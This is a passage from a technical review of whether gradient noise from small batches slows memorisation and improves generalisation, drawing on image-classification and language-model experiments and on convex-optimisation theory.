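The evidence from real images is weaker. Tang and colleagues trained two standard networks on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, and test error rose sharply above a certain batch size. But every run lasted 100 epochs, which is about 312,500 updates at the smallest batch size and about 700 at the largest. With so few updates and a learning rate of at most 0.0005, the large-batch networks may just have needed more training. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to their prediction.

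Noise in the labels can have a similar effect. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a related model in which training randomly flips labels. At first, the network's responses to the feature and to the noise both grow exponentially. The flips then keep the response to the noise within a constant range, while the response to the feature continues to grow.

### How batch size changes the time to memorise

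If learning a shared rule competes with memorising individual examples, the two can be timed separately. Song and Ye (2026) did this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* for small transformers learning division modulo a prime. They defined generalisation time as the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions, and memorisation time as the number needed to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels that carry the same amount of information as the real ones.

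Larger networks memorised faster. Some smaller ones could have stored the whole training set but learned the rule first, so they generalised without delay. The network size at which memorising and learning the rule took equally long had a rank correlation of 0.988, across ten primes, with the size at which grokking first appeared, though grokking appeared at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted.

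Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the labels occupy. Song and Ye estimated the capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter and found

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 exp(11.1f) epochs.

For example, 6,328 random labels with 115 possible values contain about 43,300 bits. For a network with 146,000 parameters, f is 0.38 and the formula gives about 800 epochs. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, f is 0.036 and the formula gives 18 epochs. Over two runs at each size, the smaller network took 814 epochs on average and the larger one took 17.

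These runs used a batch size of 512. In a separate experiment, Song and Ye varied the batch size and fitted the exponent γ in exp(γf), with time measured in steps. For the three smaller batch sizes, the table gives values from their summary curve, γ = 3.98 + 319.34/√B.

| Batch size | Exponent γ | Runs that finished memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32.2 | 5 of 45 |
| 512 | 18.1 | 18 of 45 |
| 2,048 | 11.0 | 23 of 45 |
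| Full batch | 7.2 | 31 of 45 |

So filling more of a network's capacity slows memorisation far more with small batches than with full batches. At f = 0.3, the factor exp(γf) is about 16,000 for a batch size of 128 and about 9 for full batches.

In the simplest temperature account, a network must cross a barrier to memorise, and the Kramers–Arrhenius law makes γ proportional to B/η. Raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 would then make γ 16 times as large, but the fitted value falls to about a third of its original value. Song and Ye therefore judge this account incompatible with their data, though they do not exclude every theory with barriers. They suggest instead that an update that fits one example interferes with others that share its parameters, and that batch noise may add to this interference.

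The batch-size data are provisional. At the smallest batch size, 40 of the 45 runs had not finished after 5,000 epochs, so γ depends heavily on a statistical model of how long they would have taken. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, remained on even in full-batch training. The runs also used strong weight decay. With 6,328 examples, it shrinks the weights between an example's appearances by about 5% at a batch size of 128 and by 0.1% with full batches. Part of the slowdown could therefore be the kind of forgetting that Tang and colleagues describe. Song and Ye varied the batch size only for random labels, so it is unclear whether small batches also slow generalisation, which would leave unchanged whether the network memorises or generalises first.

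### Does slower memorisation mean less memorisation?

The two theoretical models assume that the useful pattern is common and survives noise. In Tang and colleagues' model, every example contains the feature. If a useful rule applied to only two of the 200 examples, it would appear in at most two of the 100 batches in an epoch, and weight decay would tend to erase it along with the noise. Small batches would then favour common patterns over rare ones, even useful ones. Real data contain valid cases that are rare, as well as misleading shortcuts that are common.

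Networks do not always learn shared patterns first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, in full-batch training on arithmetic with some wrong labels, networks fitted the wrong labels before the right ones. The suggested reason is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a right one. This result is compatible with the claim that small batches help, but does not test that claim.

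Networks more often learn the shared pattern first and memorise the rest later. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks trained on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs, they predicted the true label for 83% to 96% of the corrupted examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. By epoch 200, they had memorised 96% to 98% of them.

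In the simulations of Tang and colleagues, the feature gives the right class for every training example, so a network that has learned it has little left to gain from memorising. Random labels are different because no shared rule can fit them. A network that eventually fits all its labels must therefore memorise the random ones, however noisy its early training was.

Complete memorisation doesn't always make a network worse at the shared rule, though. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Smaller or shallower networks became worse at telling new cats from dogs as they memorised the cars, but large, deep convolutional networks did best on test images after they had fitted every random label.

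Delaying memorisation does reduce it if training ends before the network has finished memorising. Song and Ye trained networks for up to 30,000 epochs with a batch size of 512. Two networks with f = 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorise their labels, but none of the four networks with f = 0.56 or f = 0.60 had finished memorising theirs when training stopped.

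## Do small batches improve generalisation when the data are repeated?

If gradient noise slows memorisation, small batches should give better results on new data when a network sees the same examples many times. Many experiments have found that they do. But batch size also affects how many updates the network gets, which learning rate works best and how closely the network fits the training data. Any of these could produce a difference in test accuracy even if gradient noise had no effect.

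### The gap between small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on images and speech, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data. They used Adam and continued until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but large batches gave lower test accuracy for all six networks. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points on MNIST to 5.3 points for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100 (63.1% against 57.8%). Test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap.

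The large-batch solutions were also sharper. Keskar and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss within a small box around each solution and found it was between 9 and 220 times greater with large batches. They suggested that noise pushes a network out of the basins of sharp minima. However, one of their experiments weakens the evidence for a link between sharpness and accuracy. When they trained on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, a large-batch network on CIFAR-10 reached 90.3% accuracy, against 89.8% with small batches. Its sharpness was still 469, compared with 9 for the small-batch solution without altered images. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports similarly mixed results on MNIST. Larger batches led to lower accuracy and minima with a smaller volume, but the relation between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

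Keskar and colleagues also saved a network after each of 100 small-batch epochs and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies switched after only a few epochs gained nothing from the small-batch start, while those switched later were more accurate and less sharp. The benefit of small batches therefore came from the earlier part of training and remained after the switch to large batches removed most of the noise.

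Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, showed that the gap could be closed without going back to small batches. They used SGD with momentum and compared a batch size of 4,096 with one of 128, or 256 for one network. They then changed the large-batch training in three steps:

- They raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, which is a factor of about 5.7 for a batch 32 times as large.
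- They changed batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. They calculated these statistics over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch.
- They trained for 32 times as many epochs (16 times for the network with a small batch of 256), so that the number of updates was the same as with small batches.

The table shows validation accuracy as they added each change.

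| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Normalisation in groups | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

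Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap came from too few updates, not from the batch size itself. The noise in an update has a variance proportional to η²/B, and they chose the square-root rule to keep this constant. The final large-batch runs therefore had about as much noise in each update as the small-batch runs, and just as many updates, so the result doesn't show that noise is unnecessary.

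### What a fair comparison has to control

When every run lasts the same number of epochs, a large-batch network gets far fewer updates and may need more training, as in Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Its learning rate may also be too low, since large batches often need a higher rate than small ones. And if it ends with a higher training loss, its poor test accuracy may be due to poor optimisation and be weak evidence about generalisation.

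Recent studies still have these problems. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs reached a test accuracy of 85.52% with B = 32 and 83.27% with B = 2,048. Both fitted all the training labels, which is a useful control, but the first network had about 125,000 updates and the second about 2,000. The learning rates were set by a rule rather than tuned separately for each batch size. The full-batch run reached a training accuracy of only 36.7%, so its test result can't be used to judge whether noiseless training generalises.

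Giving every run the same number of updates creates a different imbalance, because larger batches then process more data. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) illustrates this with LoRA, which adapts a language model by training small added matrices. When every run had 200 updates, larger batches generally did better. A run with B = 512 processed about 100,000 examples, roughly the whole dataset, while a run with B = 32 would have processed only 6,400. The paper concludes that when all runs process the same number of examples, large batches do worse partly because they get too few updates.

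Comparing training loss with test loss can help separate these effects. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), after the same number of epochs, small batches gave the lowest test loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but the highest training loss, so better optimisation cannot explain their advantage. On ImageNet, where the larger dataset kept the gap between training and test loss small, the batch sizes with the lowest training loss mostly had the lowest test loss too.

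### Equal updates and a tuned learning rate

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed an experiment to address the main objections. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate at each one. They averaged the best 12 of 15 runs for each setting. They calculated batch normalisation over groups of 64 examples so that its noise did not change with the batch size.

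| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

When the batch size rose from B = 2,048 to B = 16,384, the training loss fell by two-thirds, but test accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The large-batch network had as many updates, a tuned learning rate and a closer fit to the training data, so the decline can't be explained by too few updates, a poorly chosen learning rate or underfitting. It also made eight times as many passes over the data, which might have caused overfitting, but it did no better with fewer updates. The same kind of decline occurred without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-100, and in a small language model. On CIFAR-100, raising the batch size from 2,048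 to 8,192 cut the training loss from 0.132 to 0.045 and lowered test accuracy from 80.2% to 78.1%.

Accuracy was also lower at the smallest batch sizes in the table, but this is weak evidence that they had too much noise, because those runs made fewer passes over the data and fitted it less closely. When every run lasted 200 epochs and the learning rate was tuned for each batch size, plain SGD reached the same accuracy at all batch sizes up to about 512, so smaller batches had no advantage in that range. The best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, which kept η/B constant.

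The ratio η/B does not explain all the results in the table, however. The best learning rate (adjusted for momentum) was 8 at B = 2,048, 4 at B = 8,192 and 32 at B = 16,384. Accuracy was only 0.3 points lower at B = 8,192 than at B = 2,048, although the ratio was one-eighth as large. Going from B = 8,192 to B = 16,384 quadrupled the ratio, but accuracy fell by 2.1 points. One reason, suggested by Sclocchi and Wyart's work on perceptrons, may be that step size matters separately from noise at very large batch sizes.

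### Is there a best amount of noise?

Smith, Elsen and De then fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold as training got longer, but the rate that gave the best test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the initial and final rates separately, the best initial rate stayed the same for all runs longer than 400 epochs, while the best final rate fell quickly as training got longer. They interpret this to mean that there is an optimal temperature early in training, which is useful however long training lasts.

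Because the batch size was fixed, the benefit could have come from large steps as well as from noise. A smaller experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues points towards noise. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 while repeatedly raising and lowering either the learning rate or the batch size by a factor of five. Test accuracy was 90.23% when the learning rate varied, 90.24% when the batch size varied, and 88.17% when both were constant. The learning rate was constant while the batch size varied, so step size cannot have caused that improvement, although changing the batch size also changes the number of updates per epoch.

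More noise can also increase test error. Sclocchi and colleagues removed training time as a factor by using a margin-based loss, like the one in the perceptron experiments, and training until it was exactly zero. They also multiplied the network's output by a constant, which controls how far the weights must move to fit the data. When the weights moved a lot, so that the network learned new features, test error was lowest at a noise level somewhat below the point where training diverged. When the weights hardly moved, the test error of a convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images rose with η/B. With more training images, its test error first rose with η/B and then fell.

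All these runs fitted their training data completely, so differences in training budget cannot fully explain why studies disagree about noise. The amount of data also matters. When the weights hardly moved, the noise level at which test error began to improve was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the training set's size, so 16 times as much data would lower it by a factor of about four.

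### Better predictions after fitting random labels

A network can fit correct labels perfectly by learning the rule, so it is hard to tell how much it has memorised. Jastrzębski and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. They trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units for 1,000 epochs, using batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1, and momentum of 0 or 0.9. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, varies by a factor of 800 across this grid. They counted a network as having memorised the data if it reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the random labels.

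Among the networks that had memorised the labels, those with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) did better on validation images, whether the ratio was raised by a smaller batch or a larger learning rate. The batch-size result alone could be due to extra updates, since a batch size of 25 gives 40 times as many updates as a batch size of 1,000 over the same number of epochs. But a larger learning rate adds no updates, so extra updates can't explain its benefit.

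All the networks compared had fitted the random labels, so noise did not prevent memorisation in these runs, but it seems to have limited how much memorising harmed predictions for other images. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues showed that one network can learn a useful rule while memorising exceptions. These runs are also not evidence that noise helps a network escape a memorising solution, because none of the networks began from one and each kept the same settings throughout training.

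### Language models on repeated text

Min tested which batch size was best for transformers trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens of filtered web text. The models had 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied the same setting and tuned weight decay carefully, but it used a batch size of 64, the smallest that was practical on its hardware.

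The batch size B is the number of sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. One epoch takes about 480 updates at B = 512, 3,800 at B = 64 and 15,300 at B = 16. Min used AdamW and tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs for every combination of model and batch size. The search began with the best settings for a short run, then tried halving and doubling the learning rate and tripling the weight decay as training got longer.

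The table gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on 100 million tokens of text that the models had not seen, with the number of epochs in brackets.

| Batch size | 153M parameters | 474M parameters | 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 3.017 (20) |
| 32 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
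| 256 | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
| 512 | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

For the largest model, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, fell from 22.7 to 19.6. All three models did best at a batch size of 64 and did worse with smaller or larger batches. Public training recipes for models of similar size use batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences. Two published formulas for single-pass training would give batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as Min's best one for the same amount of computation.

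Min repeated part of the sweep for the 1.5B model on three different samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation between samples was at most about 0.003, much smaller than the differences between batch sizes, and B = 64 was best each time. Min did not run this check on the smaller models, so the 474M model's advantage of 0.008 at B = 64 over B = 128 is less certain. Scores on eight standard language tests were more erratic, but intermediate batch sizes tended to do best there too.

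A shortage of updates does not explain why B = 512 did badly. The shortage did hurt at first, and after one epoch the validation loss was 4.000, against 3.397 at B = 64. But the training loss at B = 512 later fell below that at B = 64, while the validation loss at B = 512 rose from 3.124 in the 8-epoch run to 3.198 in the 12-epoch run, so longer training made the large-batch model worse on new text. At B = 64 the validation loss was still improving at 20 epochs.

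### Why the smallest batch was worse again

Validation loss rose when the batch size was reduced from B = 64 to B = 16, so more noise is not always better. Min attributes the rise to the extra updates. In later epochs, the model with B = 16 had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than the model with B = 64, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

Repetition can explain only part of this difference, though. After one epoch, before any text was repeated, the validation loss at B = 16 was already 0.023 higher than at B = 64. The gap was 0.039 after four epochs and 0.040 after 20. More than half of it therefore came from something that also happens on fresh text. The noise may have slowed learning, or the settings may have suited B = 16 less well. The best learning rate at that batch size was the lowest in the listed search range, although Min reports that no value outside the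 range was ever best.

The U-shaped curve shows that reducing the batch size stops helping at some point, but it doesn't show how much noise is best. Going from B = 64 to B = 16 quadruples both the variance of each batch gradient and the number of updates per epoch. The curve might turn upwards because of too much noise, too many updates or both.

Small batches also apply weight decay more often in each epoch, which may cause more of the forgetting that Tang and colleagues describe. At the peak learning rates of Min's best runs for the 1.5B model, weight decay alone would remove about 68% of a weight's value per epoch at B = 64 and about 25% at B = 512, so the two runs clearly differed in more than their gradient noise. But Min also tried stronger weight decay at B = 512 without finding a better result, so decay cannot easily account for the whole gap.

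Min calls regularisation by noise only the likely explanation. No experiment in the sweep varied the noise while holding the number of updates fixed, and attempts to reproduce the benefits of small batches in large-batch training brought no clear, consistent improvement.

### Other regularisation reduces the benefit

If small batches help by limiting overfitting, they should matter less when something else limits it too. Min found that they did matter less after three changes to the training recipe. The new recipe cut documents into new sequences for each epoch, used the same embedding table to read and predict tokens, and extended weight decay to that table.

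For the 1.5B model, these changes lowered the loss by 0.094 at B = 512 but by only 0.031 at B = 64, which narrowed the gap between the two batch sizes from 0.147 to 0.084. B = 64 remained best for this model, but the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128. Min attributes this to the added regularisation, which reduced the benefit of gradient noise. The same pattern would appear if large batches overfitted more for a reason other than their lower gradient noise, because any method that reduces overfitting would then help them most.

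The best batch size also rose with the amount of unique text. In a trend that Min fitted to twelve combinations of model and dataset, ten times as much unique text makes the best batch about 2.3 times as large. This agrees with the finding of Vyas and colleagues that small-batch noise has no lasting benefit when every example is new. But the fit is loose and covers models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of at most three billion tokens, so it is a poor guide to the best batch size for a much larger model.

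## Can training without gradient noise generalise as well?

Small batches often beat large ones even after careful tuning, but this does not show that a network needs gradient noise to generalise, because other changes to training might give the same benefit. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* by removing the noise and looking for changes that would make up for it.

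### Full-batch training that reaches 95%

They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With batches of 128, SGD reached 95.70% accuracy on validation images after 300 epochs. Full-batch gradient descent with the same settings reached 75.42%. It makes one update per epoch, so it made 300 updates, compared with 117,000 for SGD. The table shows the effect of each change they made next. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

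| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, B = 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty on gradient norms | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The longer run also used a different learning rate, which rose to 0.4 over the first 400 updates and then fell to about 0.1. The loss still spiked occasionally, but clipping made the spikes less harmful. Whenever the gradient was longer than 0.25, the researchers shortened it to 0.25 and kept its direction, which limits how far one update can move the parameters.

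With clipping, full-batch descent reached the same training loss as SGD, 0.0017, but its validation error was about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. Since both fitted the training data equally well, the remaining gap was a difference in generalisation.

To close the gap, the researchers added the penalty on squared batch gradients from the modified loss that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD. They computed it over fixed blocks of 128 images, without random sampling. Differences between examples cancel less in smaller blocks, which makes the penalty stricter and may explain why reducing the blocks from 128 images to 32 helped.

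With the penalty, doubling the learning rate raised accuracy from 94.70% to 95.54%, but without it, accuracy fell slightly, from 93.85% to 93.75%. Clipping was still important, as accuracy was 91.08% in a single run with the penalty but no clipping.

Training still randomly flipped and cropped the images. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by preparing ten altered copies of every image in advance and using the same copies throughout. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% with a doubled learning rate.

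The method also worked on three larger networks without further tuning. Full-batch accuracy was between 96.06% and 96.21%, slightly above SGD's 95.65% to 95.80%. However, the method needs much more computation than SGD, because it makes ten times as many passes over the data and the penalty roughly doubles the work in each pass.

### Unnecessary does not mean ineffective

These experiments show that a network can generalise well on CIFAR-10 without gradient noise, but not that the noise has no effect when it is present. Full-batch descent needed an explicit penalty to match SGD, and that penalty came from an analysis of what SGD does implicitly. Adding the same penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy (95.81% against 95.70%), most likely because SGD already had most of the benefit.

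The result therefore counts against theories that require randomness, such as those where a network must cross a barrier by chance. It fits theories in which noise matters because it steers training towards parameters where the examples' gradients agree. Geiping and colleagues add that full-batch descent with large steps may itself be chaotic, so a statistical description of its path could still be useful.

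The experiments also provide little evidence about memorising wrong answers, because the networks trained on CIFAR-10's original labels. They did not test whether the penalty would limit the damage from random labels, as a high η/B seemed to do in the experiments of Jastrzębski and colleagues.

### Adding artificial noise

If noise helps, adding it to large-batch training should recover some of the benefit of small batches. The simplest kinds of noise help little. When Geiping and colleagues added random noise to the full-batch gradient, accuracy fell from 75.42% to 61.41%. Multiplicative noise raised accuracy from 75.42% to only 79.25%. Both runs had just 300 updates, so they are a weak test, but Zhu and colleagues also found that isotropic noise did not reproduce the effect of SGD.

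Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, found a computationally efficient way to give artificial noise the same covariance as batch noise. Their method uses every example in every step but gives each a random weight. With 1,000 examples and B = 10, ordinary SGD gives ten examples a weight of 0.1 and the rest zero, so the weights have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. Drawing all 1,000 weights from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives nearly the same noise covariance, although almost half the weights are negative.

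Training with this noise matched the test accuracy of SGD on small sets of clothing and house-number images, and on CIFAR-10. Several other distributions of weights worked as well, so the shape of the noise did not seem to matter. The researchers then applied random weights within large batches and tuned the size of the noise. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way generalised as well as one trained with small batches, while ordinary large-batch training did worse.

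In *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, Mori and Ueda (2020) used two independent batches of the same size. If their gradients are g₁ and g₂, each update follows

αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α > 1.

The coefficients α and 1 − α add up to 1, so the average step is unchanged, but the noise covariance is multiplied by α² + (1 − α)². With α = 2, the update follows 2g₁ − g₂, and the noise variance is five times as large. If only the covariance mattered, this would be equivalent to dividing the batch size by five.

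Three networks were trained with Adam until the training loss fell below 0.001, so each fitted its data closely. The table compares the best small batch with a batch of 5,000 and the best value of α.

| Dataset | Best ordinary batch | Accuracy | α at B = 5,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 900 | 90.17% | 3 | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88.05% | 10 | 88.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 600 | 61.40% | 5 | 61.53% |

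Mori and Ueda conclude that large batches with enhanced noise do better than small batches. But the differences are at most about 0.2 points, and they chose the best setting on each side by test accuracy, so the safer conclusion is that the two perform about equally well. Equal performance is still good evidence that noise itself has an effect, because the batch size and initial learning rate stayed the same as the noise level α changed. However, more noise lengthened training, so the number of updates also varied.

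### Why the noise has to depend on the data

In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) offer a reason why generic noise is a poor substitute for gradient noise. They built a problem with two parameters and 30 possible examples. Each example's loss has a dip at (7, 7) and a second dip or bump elsewhere. A training set is 30 random draws from these examples, with replacement, so several second dips can coincide by chance and create a false minimum.

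In one training set, the false minimum was deeper and wider than the true one at (7, 7). SGD still ended at the true minimum, where the examples' gradients varied less. Over 100 starting points, SGD had a lower average test loss than full-batch descent did, either with or without added Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise doesn't depend on how much the examples' gradients vary, so it contains no information about which minimum is false.

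This challenges the idea that any noise will do, but it does not contradict Geiping and colleagues' result, because Lan and colleagues did not test full-batch descent with a penalty on gradient differences. When they added such penalties to SGD, the test loss fell further in sparse regression and, at suitable penalty strengths, in a small image network. SGD's own noise may therefore provide less of this regularisation than a network could benefit from.

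### Attempts with language models

Min wanted to combine the regularising effect of small batches with the speed of large ones, which can use more processors at once. Several methods failed in the repeated-text experiments. Shrinking the batch gradually during training gave no better loss for a given training time, and neither did training several copies of a model separately and merging their weights. Adding structured noise to large-batch gradients caused repeated gradient spikes and made training unstable.

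Shrinking batches may have failed because this method adds most of its noise late in training. Yang and colleagues found that noise changed which valley a small network reached mainly before the training loss became low. The unstable runs are poor evidence about whether structured noise can regularise a language model.

Periodically synchronised local training was more promising. In the version called DiLoCo, several workers each train their own copy of the model for 32 steps on smaller batches. A second optimiser then uses the workers' changes to update the shared model. The table shows results for the 1.5B model. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

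| Training | Loss, 3,815 updates | Loss, 5,722 updates | HellaSwag, 3,815 updates | HellaSwag, 5,722 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 512 | 3.137 | 3.091 | 40.50% | 40.71% |
| B = 1,024 | 3.128 | 3.122 | 39.86% | 43.20% |
| B = 1,024 with DiLoCo | 3.139 | 3.128 | 42.71% | 45.81% |

DiLoCo improved HellaSwag accuracy but not validation loss. The comparison is somewhat biased in DiLoCo's favour, because Min tried four DiLoCo configurations and reported the best result for each measure separately. Min considers the results promising but inconclusive.

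None of these methods matched the benefit of small batches clearly and consistently. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore not carry over to language models, although the attempts Min describes did not include a penalty on block gradients.

### Problems where full-batch descent is provably worse

SGD has a much stronger theoretical advantage in stochastic convex optimisation. Here each example's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and its slope is bounded. The parameters lie in a ball of radius 1, and the aim is to bring the average loss on new examples within ε of the best possible. SGD can do this in a single pass over about 1/ε² examples, taking one step per example.

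In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) proved that full-batch gradient descent can need about 1/ε⁴ steps to get within ε of the lowest achievable expected loss, while SGD needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million steps instead of 10,000, up to constants.

Their proof constructs a problem in which each example penalises movement along a random half of the coordinates. With enough coordinates, there are some that no training example penalises, although about half of new examples penalise each of them. The full gradient combines all the training examples, so it reveals which coordinates these are. Small extra terms in the loss then make gradient descent move a distance η along a different one of these coordinates at each step.

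After T steps, the parameters have moved η in each of T perpendicular directions, a total distance of η√T. The loss on new examples grows in proportion to this distance, so η√T must be at most about ε, which means ηT must be at most about ε√T. But reaching a good solution can require ηT to be at least about 1/ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε√T is at least about 1/ε, so T must be at least about 1/ε⁴.

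Penalising the squared size of the parameters does not reduce the number of steps needed. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extends the 1/ε⁴ requirement to every method that uses the training data only through full-batch gradients and loss values. Adding momentum, adaptive step sizes, or any regulariser or noise that does not depend on the data does not remove the requirement.

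This theorem does not cover the substitutes that succeeded on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues' penalty uses the gradients of separate blocks, and the noise used by Wu, Hu and colleagues gives each example its own weight. Both use information about how the examples differ, which is lost when gradients are averaged over the full batch.

### Why the theorems may not apply to neural networks

The theorems prove that hard problems exist but don't show that they are common. The original construction needs at least T × 2ⁿ⁺⁵ parameters for n examples and T steps, which is about 13 billion for only 20 examples and 400 steps. Later constructions need only a number proportional to n, which large networks easily exceed, but they still use loss functions designed to make the algorithm fail. For convex losses that are smooth enough, or that curve upwards strongly enough in every direction, full-batch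 descent can generalise in far fewer steps.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and on CIFAR-10, unlike in the convex case, full-batch descent needed fewer updates than SGD. It matched SGD with 3,000 updates instead of 117,000, although each update used the whole dataset.

There is also a more basic reason why we can learn little about gradient noise from the theorems. In a single pass, each SGD step uses a new example, so it cannot depend on examples that come later. SGD therefore cannot single out the coordinates that the whole training set leaves unpenalised. This protection comes from using fresh data, so SGD loses it once examples repeat.

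Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that SGD can overfit on its second pass through the data. With n training examples and a learning rate of about 1/√n, one pass brings the loss on new examples to within about 1/√n of the best possible. A second pass can raise that excess to a level that does not shrink as n grows. From the second pass on, the worst-case excess is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps, which is the same as for full-batch gradient descent. SGD still has gradient noise in the second pass, so the noise alone does not prevent overfitting in these problems.

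## Can noise free a network that has already memorised?

Most of the experiments so far trained networks from random parameters, so they show what noise can prevent. Testing whether noise can free a network requires starting from parameters that already memorise the training data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) did this with standard image networks in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*.

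### Retraining after random labels

They made several copies of every training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted the labels, then continued training from this memorising solution on the original images with correct labels. This second stage used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0.001 over 350 epochs.

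The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Plain SGD has no momentum, weight decay, or random crops and flips. Training accuracy was above 99.9% in every row.

| Training on correct labels | From random parameters | From the random-label solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random image changes | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
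| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With image changes and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The gradient noise in plain SGD did not undo the effect of first training the network on random labels. Test accuracy was 29 points lower after this pretraining, although the network fitted the correct labels perfectly with or without it. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four architectures on four datasets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 points on CIFAR-100.

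Gradient noise was high when the labels changed, because the network now had the wrong answer for most training images. But it could fit the correct labels by moving only 0.21 times the length of its final parameter vector, compared with 0.95 times when starting from random parameters. The noise faded once the network fitted the correct labels.

With all three additions, the relative distance was 12.4. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network travelled far from the bad solution, but weight decay also shrinks the vector they divide by. Shrinking every parameter to about a thirteenth of its value would give the same figure.

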